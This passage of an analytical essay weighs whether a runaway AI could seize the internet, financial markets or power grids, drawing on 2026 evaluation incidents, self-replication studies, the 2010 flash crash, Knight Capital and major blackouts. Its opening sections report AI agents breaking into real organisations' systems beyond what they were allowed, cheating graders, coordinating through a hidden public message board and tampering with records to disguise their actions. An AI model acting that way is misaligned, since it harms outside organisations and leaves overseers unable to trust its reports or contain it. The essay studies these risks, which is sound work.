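OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results. In six runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that provided the test environment.

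The three models involved behaved differently when there were signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but carried on, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026.
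- A newer research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and warns against reading a trend into three cases. This seems fair, since the models used an internet connection someone had left open and mostly believed they were in an exercise, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break out first. Still, neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

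Later in the year, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used a public wiki as a message board. In late September, *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investment website, reported that OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents.

### Loss of control or negligence?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three people who investigated it for METR, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

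Others blame careless engineering. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax and that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, also called the break-in an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

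There is good evidence that OpenAI was negligent. It left its monitors off, let a test continue after an alert, and restarted testing without understanding what had gone wrong. When it later repeated the tests with the instructions and software that its public products use, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

Misra's point about training is also partly right. OpenAI found that training had rewarded a model involved in the attack for cheating in increasingly elaborate ways. It thinks the agents learned to contact one another because it had trained models to work in teams on other tasks. But this is not very reassuring, because OpenAI didn't mean to teach its agents to cheat or set up secret message boards. If ordinary training can produce such behaviour by accident, it may do so at other companies too.

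It also matters that ExploitGym is a hacking test. An agent told to break into one computer could easily go on to break into another, while an agent doing someone's accounts might never try. The incidents in May count against this explanation, though, because the agent that first tried to get through the package service was filling in a spreadsheet.

METR later read the agents' reasoning and found that many knew they were cheating and that the attack was out of bounds. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the agents might not have regarded their actions as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee may still have been right that the agents didn't want to do damage.

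OpenAI was careless, and its agents also crossed boundaries that they recognised. The agents' behaviour matters more for takeover because better security won't necessarily change what agents are inclined to do when they find a gap.

The incident supports part of the argument that AI systems would seek power as a means to other ends. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. They were only trying to get a passing score. But the incident doesn't show that they would have seized anything larger, and METR didn't investigate whether they would have been willing to do more serious harm.

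METR's evidence has other limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material to analyse that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR says its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The agents under investigation had also tampered with some of the records. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had successfully disguised some of their actions. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer rather than people, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more extensive tampering. Anyone trying to stop a takeover would depend on similar records to find out what an AI had done.

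### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development, Dario Amodei (2026) drew a much more alarming conclusion from the incident. He described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely without their owners' knowledge. Amodei published the essay in September 2026, so his window runs from March to September 2027. He was warning about what a swarm might be able to do by then, not predicting that one would do it.

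Many security experts were unconvinced. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. Amodei's essay gives few details of how the swarm would take over the internet.

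Other experts replied that a swarm wouldn't need the whole internet to do great harm. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thought it could have a global impact by compromising a few widely used software providers. In 2024, a faulty update from one such provider, a security firm, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. Ortutay adds that schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to install security fixes, so many would remain weakly defended even if large technology companies protected themselves quickly.

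These replies make enormous damage more plausible, but they don't show that an AI could control what it had damaged. The faulty update in 2024 disrupted airlines and hospitals but gave nobody power over them. Whoever runs a botnet does control the computers in it, but an AI that controlled a million household devices still couldn't direct a bank or a power company. Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice.

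### The computing power a runaway AI would need

An ordinary botnet costs little to run because its software is simple, but AI agents also need a model and enough computing power to run it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that this puts "a clear leash" on an AI swarm. If the swarm depends on a commercial model, the supplier can watch it and cut off its access. If it uses a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to provide the computers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that the most advanced models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host them.

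Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, replied that an AI might rent or steal computing power, and that the hardware's owner and the people paying for it might not know what was running there. The Hugging Face incident gives this some support, since OpenAI took 11 days to discover what agents were doing on its own computers. But it also supports Lee's view, because the agents never left those computers and OpenAI could stop them once it knew.

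A month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which tested whether small models could copy themselves across cheap internet-connected devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Stronger models completed the whole process, but only in simplified tests with some security measures removed, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a separate test by Palisade Research in which models also copied themselves between vulnerable machines. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals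 using such agents than about an AI going out of control on its own.

An AI that spread in this way would be hard to stop because there would be no central place to switch it off. It might also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. Growing from one device to ten million takes about 23 doublings, which would take ten weeks at three days each, or more than five months at a week each, even if nobody removed any copies. An AI that started with thousands of devices could reach ten million sooner, but defenders would also have more chances to notice it.

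Small models can run in more places than large ones, but they are much less capable than the models that attacked Hugging Face. An AI running on a botnet of household devices would struggle to improve itself, because AI research requires specialised chips that a few large companies own. Anthropic suggests that small models might eventually get into data centres, which would give them far more computing power, but the owners could disconnect the machines if they noticed.

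Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the research interesting but thought it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Anthropic does sell AI systems, but that doesn't show whether its results are wrong. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more concerned. He thought an AI that could spread across many devices and improvise ways into new ones might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considered the scenario reasonable to study but warned against treating it as a prediction, because nobody yet knows how likely it is.

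People will be able to check part of the argument before Amodei's window opens. Zhou and Freeman projected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would be able to copy themselves from start to finish in the simplified tests by the end of 2026. Success would weaken the objection that a runaway AI needs a data centre to survive, but an AI that could do this would still be far from able to hold the entire internet.

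## Could an AI take financial markets out of human hands?

Computers already do most of the trading in financial markets. People control it by writing the rules that the software trades under, and they can halt trading or cancel trades afterwards, but they don't approve each trade. Automated trading went badly wrong in the United States in May 2010 and August 2012. Official investigations of both episodes give a good idea of how well this kind of control works when nobody is trying to defeat it.

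### Who commands a market

A share trade involves several organisations. A trading firm's software sends an order to an exchange, whose computers match it with somebody else's. A clearing house then stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral, so that if one goes bankrupt, the other still gets what it is owed. In the United States, the shares and the money change hands one business day later. Regulators write the rules for all these firms, and central banks can lend to keep banks and markets going in a crisis.

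Only trading firms and exchanges act at machine speed. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, told Congress that US markets had handled more than 17 million share trades in one hour that day, or almost 5,000 a second. Clearing houses and central banks work over hours and days, and regulators can take months to write a rule. When a response is needed within seconds, people must decide on it in advance and leave software to carry it out.

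### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that afternoon, partly because of worries about Greece's finances, when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contract, known as the E-mini, follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, according to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, it would try to sell 900, rising to 4,500 if they had exchanged 50,000. But heavy trading doesn't always mean there are plenty of willing buyers, because panic also produces it.

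Some firms make their money by buying from people in a hurry to sell and reselling soon afterwards. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the contract that day and on the three days before, and found that these firms together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. Other traders were selling too. According to the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, while longer-term sellers as a group sold about 80,000.

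By 2:45 p.m. orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or withdraw orders. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

The stock exchanges had no such pause, and shares kept falling. The Dow Jones index lost 573 points in five minutes and reached its low at 2:47, 9.16% below the previous day's close. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Some shares had no real buyers left, so automatic sell orders went to placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped such trades, whereas software follows its instructions whatever the result.

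CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, credits the pause with helping prices recover. It has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim: futures stopped falling at once, while shares kept falling for more than a minute. Still, buyers might have come back anyway, and we can't rule that out from a single crash.

Officials from the stock exchanges did the rest of the repair. As the markets closed, they agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before that period, which undid trades in 286 securities. An investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. The Dow ended the day down 3.2%.

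Five days later Schapiro, who chaired the US stock market regulator (the SEC), still couldn't name a single cause. The SEC and its counterpart for futures, the CFTC, published their findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Prices had recovered almost five months before regulators explained the fall. A halt can therefore work even if nobody knows what the software is doing, which would be useful against an AI whose plans people couldn't follow.

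### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order system began sending unintended orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a software update that a technician had failed to copy to one of eight servers. Old code on that server could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more. The system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

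Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw positions piling up in one account, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limit and couldn't block orders. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

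When the orders stopped after 45 minutes, Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Within a year, its parent company had merged with another firm.

Knight's staff had the authority to disconnect the system throughout, and OpenAI's staff could have stopped their test at any time during the attack on Hugging Face. Both groups had a working switch but were slow to use it because they didn't understand what was happening. The five-second pause in 2010 didn't require anyone to understand the problem.

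Knight's failure ruined one firm's finances but did not endanger the financial system. In lecture slides on AI and finance, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) groups runaway algorithms and trading outages with fraud as harms that matter but are not systemic.

### Halts, price bands and checks

US markets now have several safeguards against such failures.

| Safeguard | What triggers it | What happens |
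|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt, first two levels | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | Share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, third level | The index falls 20%, at any time of day | Share trading stops for the rest of the day |
| Price bands on single shares | A share's price moves too far from its average over the last five minutes; the narrowest bands are 5% | Trades outside the band can't go through; after 15 seconds at the limit, trading pauses for five minutes |
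| Pre-trade checks | An order looks mistaken or would take a firm past its credit or capital limit | The broker's system should reject the order |
| Cancellation | A trade took place at a price far from a reference price | The exchange annuls the trade |

The SEC approved the price bands in 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The Dow's fall of more than 9% in May 2010 was too small to stop the market under the rules then in force, but a similar fall in the S&P 500 would stop it now. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, also lists limits of 7%, 13% and 20% for some share-index futures. Coordination matters because orders can move elsewhere. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in fast-falling shares while other exchanges carried on, and some people thought this made matters worse by sending sellers to places with fewer buyers.

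The SEC adopted the rule on pre-trade checks in November 2010, before the Knight failure, and Knight's own review concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, but the firm fixed only that problem and did not look for others. The SEC thought that having a second person check the 2012 update could have prevented the failure.

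These safeguards apply to AI traders too, and being clever doesn't help an AI trade during a halt. But they react only to unusual prices and orders, so an AI that placed modest orders at normal prices would never trigger them. They also work only if the exchange's computers follow its rules, which depends on computer security.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Financial firms buy much of their software and computing from the same few companies. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), interrupted important banking and payment services. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud-computing company, took banking apps and trading platforms offline for hours.

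The Bank of England warned that a similar failure at an AI supplier could leave many firms unable to make urgent payments, especially if they couldn't switch quickly to another. Britain has had special rules for critical suppliers since 2024, and the Bank expects some AI companies might come under them.

An AI supplier could do more than cause an outage, because its product makes decisions. If many banks let the same model choose whom to lend to or what to trade, and that model had aims of its own, it could steer all of them at once without breaking anything. The Bank was concerned about shared mistakes, not hidden aims, but its 2024 survey is relevant to both, because around half of the firms that responded had only a partial understanding of the AI they used.

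### What financial authorities expect

In April 2025 the Bank's main worry about AI trading was that firms with similar models would buy the same assets and then sell them at the same time, making a fall in prices worse. It also said that a trading model might learn that it makes more money when markets are in trouble and act to cause that trouble, and that models might collude without their managers knowing. The Bank saw possible benefits too, since better risk management could leave fewer firms forced to sell in a crisis. It didn't think fully autonomous AI trading was widespread yet.

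Officials became more worried in 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world ...". Later that month an industry group convened by the Bank declared British finance "prepared" for such models, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). But in May the Bank, the finance ministry and the Financial Conduct Authority warned in a joint statement, quoted by Insurance Journal, that the leading models could already hack better than a skilled professional, faster and at lower cost.

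More people can carry out attacks when they are cheaper. The BIS, an international bank owned by central banks, put the cost of an attack using cheaper models at as little as $50 to $100. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note for the International Monetary Fund by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), describes the threat to financial stability as "rapidly escalating", though it does not treat entirely new kinds of attack as the core problem. The same models can help banks find and repair their own weaknesses. According to the security news site teiss, the Bank said in July that it was unclear whether better AI favoured attackers or defenders.

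Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In August he warned the G20 governments that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms withstand disruption, and is preparing an exercise on several cyber incidents at once (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*).

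Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an AI agent does. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech, she said that the spring's advances had surprised central banks and that they should prepare for more surprises. The Bank has been testing whether AI trading agents would herd in a sell-off. It is also researching "kill switches" for them, according to the OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026). In November, its Financial Policy Committee warned that as firms use agents more widely in payments, trading and investment, the agents could amplify price swings and cash shortages (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

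These warnings are mostly about criminals, accidents and copycat trading. They support the view that AI could badly disrupt markets, but offer little evidence either way about an AI trying to take control of them.

The same is true of a much-quoted warning from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI. He told the Guardian in an interview published on 3 November 2026 that he expected a major AI incident in 2026 or 2027. EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026) reports that one of his examples was an event that takes the financial system down for a week. Landymore's *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (2026) reports that Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, had already advised people to keep a few weeks' spending money in cash.

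A week-long disruption would last more than 200 times as long as Knight's failure. It would probably take repeated attacks, damage to records and backups, or the loss of something that finance depends on, such as electricity. Advances in AI hacking make such a disruption more plausible than it was in 2025, but neither the flash crash nor Knight's failure came close to one.

### Disruption, lockout and capture

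An AI could probably disrupt a market, since a selling program and an incomplete software update have each done it by accident. The damage might be much worse if the AI kept attacking while people tried to recover.

In a lockout, the exchange would keep matching trades after its operators had lost control of it. The operators could still cut its power or network connections, and brokers could stop sending it orders. Either step would turn the lockout into a disruption. The United States also has several competing exchanges (Schapiro called in the heads of six after the flash crash), and controlling one would not give an AI control of the others.

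A more plausible form of lockout is a trading system that people are afraid to switch off. Knight still held more than $6 billion of unwanted positions after its orders stopped. If AI agents managed positions for hundreds of firms, anyone shutting them down would need a plan for the positions left behind. Firms are unlikely to become that dependent on AI within weeks, but a fast takeoff could come after years of growing dependence.

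Capture would mean that the AI decided, day after day, what things cost and who owned them. This would be difficult because ownership is a legal matter. A share is a claim on a company, and the exchange's computers hold only one record of who has traded it. Brokers, clearing houses and the companies themselves also keep records, and courts can order them to correct an entry or freeze an account. If an AI awarded itself a billion shares, the company's directors could refuse to recognise it as a shareholder. To keep what it had taken, the AI would have to control or persuade the people who enforce the law.

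Authorities' ability to restore falsified records makes lasting capture much harder than disruption, but they can restore a record only if they know what it originally contained. If an AI had made small changes in many places for months, innocent people would have bought and sold on the basis of false entries, and undoing the fraud would take property from some of them. Several countries might also have to agree on the remedy. Exchanges agreed on one within hours after the 2010 flash crash, but they all had reliable records and only had to choose which trades to cancel.

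### Money earned or stolen

An AI can make money from a market without controlling it. The AI copies in Karnofsky's scenario do so by trading, and the existing safeguards would not stop them. Exchanges cancel trades made at absurd prices, but they don't cancel trades because the trader is too successful. The law that makes markets difficult to capture would even protect an AI's profits if they were in the name of a person or company willing to act for it.

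Stolen money is less secure, since banks can freeze it and courts can order its return. Some of it would still be hard to recover, because Bitcoin payments, for example, have no clearing house and nobody can simply cancel them. The Bank of England also expects that criminals could use AI to evade banks' money-laundering checks, and an AI acting for itself could presumably do the same.

An AI would find it difficult to make a lot of money this way both quickly and quietly. Large, fast trades move prices against the trader, as happened to the seller in 2010, and regulators can later see which accounts made them. Smaller trades attract less attention but make money more slowly. Within a few weeks, an AI might plausibly make enough to rent computers and pay people to help it, which is all it would need in most published scenarios. Buying control of large companies would take far more money, and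 the purchases would be public.

A week-long outage like the one Hinton described would also hurt the AI, because it couldn't pay its helpers or the companies it rented computers from.

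## Could an AI take a power grid out of human hands?

Unlike an exchange, which can suspend trading, a power grid can't pause while people work out what has gone wrong. Grids store only a small part of the electricity they carry, so power stations have to produce most of it at the moment customers use it. Machines therefore handle the first response to a fault, and people do most of their work before or after a failure.

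### How a grid stays in balance

Large grids carry alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The big generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets this frequency. If customers use more power than the stations supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

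How fast it falls depends on the inertia constant, H. This is the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full output from the energy of their rotation alone. Suppose that H is 5 seconds on a 50 Hz grid, and the grid suddenly loses 5% of its supply. The standard "swing equation", which *Definition and Formulation of Inertia Service Incorporating Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) describes, then gives the initial fall:

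(share of supply lost × normal frequency) / 2H = (0.05 × 50) / (2 × 5) = 0.25 Hz per second

The generators start with five seconds' worth of output stored in their rotation, and each second they lose a twentieth of a second's worth, or 1% of the store. The energy of a spinning object is proportional to the square of its speed, so losing 1% of the energy slows the generators by only about 0.5%, which lowers the grid's frequency by 0.25 Hz.

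Grids tolerate very little change in frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the United States starts disconnecting customers automatically when the frequency drops from 60 to 59.5 Hz. In the example, a fall of the same proportion would take less than two seconds, which is too short for anyone to diagnose the fault and correct it by hand. Usually, power stations detect the change and raise their output without any action from the control room. If that isn't enough, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers so that the rest can keep their supply.

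Control-room staff work on a scale of minutes and hours. They schedule power stations to meet expected demand and keep the grid able to survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, North American operators had no more than 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Neither human operators nor an AI in charge of the control room could send electricity down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path. Both would have to redirect it mainly by changing how much each power station produces.

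### Two accidents and two attacks

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The control-room staff didn't know, so they took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's main lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, and each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines. Neighbouring operators phoned about the problems, but FirstEnergy's staff discounted information that conflicted with their screens.

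The company's computer staff had restarted a failed server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they hadn't checked with the control room that the alarms were working. When they learned at 3:42 that the alarms were still out, they discussed a complete restart. They decided against it because the operators were afraid of losing the rest of their control system while the grid was so precarious. Shortly after 4 p.m., the failure spread across eight states and Ontario.

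FirstEnergy's control system kept collecting accurate data and could still carry out orders, but the operators lost control because they couldn't see that they needed to act. Investigators concluded that the company could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

In December 2015, attackers cut the power at three local electricity distribution companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state. The attackers briefly controlled the switches in place of the companies' dispatchers. They also damaged control computers, apparently to delay the recovery. SANS, a security training institute, reports that crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand while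 the control system was still down. It warns that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their networks this way.

The accidental blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began with a rise in voltage rather than a change in frequency. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected themselves to avoid damage. Many of them had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and caused more disconnections. The grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, explains that Spain had equipment for lowering the voltage but had connected only about 58% of its capacity. Operators had to connect the rest manually and ran out of time.

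Automatic load shedding worked as designed but failed to stop the blackout, because it was designed mainly to respond to falling frequency. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* adds that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of the small rooftop solar systems that also dropped out. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects some commentators' claim that a lack of inertia was to blame. The expert panel's simulations also showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

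Eight months later, during a cold and snowy spell, attackers struck Polish energy sites. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national cybersecurity response team, describes damage to control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms. The farms kept generating, but the distribution operator could no longer control them remotely. Security software blocked an attempt to wipe the computers of a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant, where a steam turbine had shut down. Its operators responded quickly enough to keep heat flowing to 50,000 residents.

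| Event | Scale | Duration | What operators could not see or direct | How command returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US; more than a week of rolling blackouts in parts of Ontario | Alarms at one company, whose staff didn't know they had failed | Operators restored supply in stages; the company learned that night that its alarms needed a full restart |
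| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers | Three to six hours | Dispatchers lost sight of the network and control of switches | Crews operated substations by hand |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | More than 50 million people | About 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain | Rooftop solar; voltage that rose faster than staff could respond | Operators restarted some areas from within and powered others from France and Morocco |
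| Poland, December 2025 | More than 30 wind and solar farms and two heat and power plants | A short outage at the smaller plant; no loss of generation at the farms | Remote control of the farms | Staff at the smaller plant kept heat flowing and ended the outage |

The accidents did far more damage than the attacks. This is some evidence that a large blackout is hard to cause on purpose, especially since CERT Polska judged that the attackers in Poland had a purely destructive aim. But two attacks are a small sample, and people carried out both. The accidents also show that a local problem can bring down a whole grid when operators and automatic defences are unprepared for it.

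### Keeping control and restarting

An industrial control system is the set of computers and devices that monitor and operate physical equipment, such as substations and power plants. CISA advises companies to isolate these systems from the internet and other untrusted networks. Where outsiders need data, a one-way link can send measurements out while physically preventing commands from coming in. This resembles Luuk's proposal to make dangerous digital actions depend on something outside the computer. But complete isolation is hard for a modern grid, because a company that depends on scattered wind and solar farms needs to control them remotely.

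CISA also tells companies to assume that the control system may be "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", and to prepare to run or shut down their equipment safely without it. A company that does this is preparing for an intruder, human or AI, to take over the system, as well as for the system to break down. The plan works only if enough staff know how to operate the equipment and can reach it.

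Security and reliability rules used to be largely voluntary in North America. The investigators of the 2003 blackout made it their first recommendation that reliability rules become mandatory, with substantial penalties. Denholm and colleagues note that US grid operators can now face fines for failing to maintain the systems that keep the frequency steady. Spain's experience shows why penalties matter, since some of its conventional power stations fell short of the voltage support requirements and faced no penalty for it.

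Restarting a grid after a total failure is slow, because most power stations need electricity to run their pumps and controls before they can generate any. Engineers begin with "black-start" plants, which need no outside power and are often hydroelectric plants with their own batteries or small generators. The first plant powers a line to a second one, and engineers connect customers in blocks small enough for the two plants to handle. This creates an island, a small grid running by itself, which engineers can later synchronize with other islands and connect to them.

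Spain's attempts to do this failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. Some black-start plants were hard to start, and solar generation that nobody could control made it difficult to keep the islands stable. The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years. Spain and Portugal were also lucky that the grids in France and Morocco were still running. A blackout across most of Europe would leave operators with fewer neighbouring grids to draw on.

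### Power, telecoms and payments

Restoring a grid takes many phone calls. After the Iberian collapse, transmission operators could still use their own voice systems, but some distribution companies and power stations lost theirs, which slowed the restoration. Many mobile-phone masts have batteries for only a few hours, so a long blackout can cut off the people restoring the grid. The panel recommended that grid operators and important power stations have communications that work for at least 24 hours in a blackout without relying on public networks.

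Electronic payments need both electricity and communications. A card terminal has to reach a bank, whose computers also need power. If the outage lasts, companies may also have trouble paying for fuel for their backup generators. They can keep paper records and settle up later for a while, but the generators will stop if they run out of fuel.

These dependencies make a long blackout much worse than a short one, and they could turn an attack on one system into a failure of all three. Such a failure would also hamper an AI that needed telecoms to give orders.

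### The place of AI in grid operation

Most of the automation on a grid isn't AI. The devices that disconnect customers and generators follow fixed rules that engineers chose, and FirstEnergy already had software that adjusted power stations automatically in 2003. In 2026 grid companies use machine learning mainly for planning and for forecasting demand, wind and sunshine. There is little public evidence that operators of large grids let an AI model switch lines or power stations by itself, though there are few good figures. None of the causes ENTSO-E identified for the Iberian blackout involved AI.

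This could change within a few years. A 2024 RAND Corporation study, summarised in NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, predicted that AI would spread through critical infrastructure but very likely remain narrow for the next ten years. Recent forecasts put AGI much sooner than that. Data centres may also start helping to balance supply and demand. *Grid Frequency Stability Support Potential of Data Center* (2025) assesses how much they could help steady the grid's frequency by varying their power use.

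Companies have good reason to automate after events like the Iberian collapse, which people were too slow to prevent. The panel recommended automatic control of the equipment that operators had been switching by hand. That doesn't require AI, and a simple device with one job is easier to trust than a general model with access to the whole control room. But *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) names power grids among the critical systems in which people might deliberately deploy a highly capable AI and then lose control. It also describes a passive form of loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Staff who approved an AI's suggestions for years might forget how to manage without it, and a company that no longer needed field crews every day might not keep enough of them for an emergency.

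### How much of a grid could an AI hold?

Geoffrey Hinton has warned that an AI capable of sophisticated hacking could disrupt a power grid. It probably could, because human attackers have already done so. An AI might affect more companies at once than they did and keep interfering while the companies tried to recover. The Ukrainian attackers tried to slow the recovery and delayed it by only a few hours, but they targeted local networks that crews could run by hand. Spain's grid was difficult to restart even though nobody was interfering. A blackout lasting weeks is therefore more plausible with a persistent, highly capable attacker than past incidents alone suggest.

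Lockout has happened on a small scale, when the Polish farms kept producing power after the distribution operator lost remote control of them. How long a lockout lasts depends largely on how quickly people can reach the equipment. At one of the Ukrainian companies, the attackers disconnected 30 substations. If each substation took a team two hours, ten teams could visit all 30 in six hours. For 3,000 substations, ten teams would need 25 days of continuous work, and a hundred teams would need two and a half days. An AI could therefore lock people out of a thinly staffed grid for weeks, but only if the grid kept running without them.

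Capturing a grid is much harder, because people with physical access to the equipment would be trying to stop the AI. North America had nearly 3,500 electricity organisations in 2004, with different owners, staff and equipment. A grid also needs constant physical work. The 2003 blackout began with overgrown trees, which an AI can't cut back from a control-room computer. Without many robots, it would need people to repair lines, deliver fuel and not interfere with the switches.

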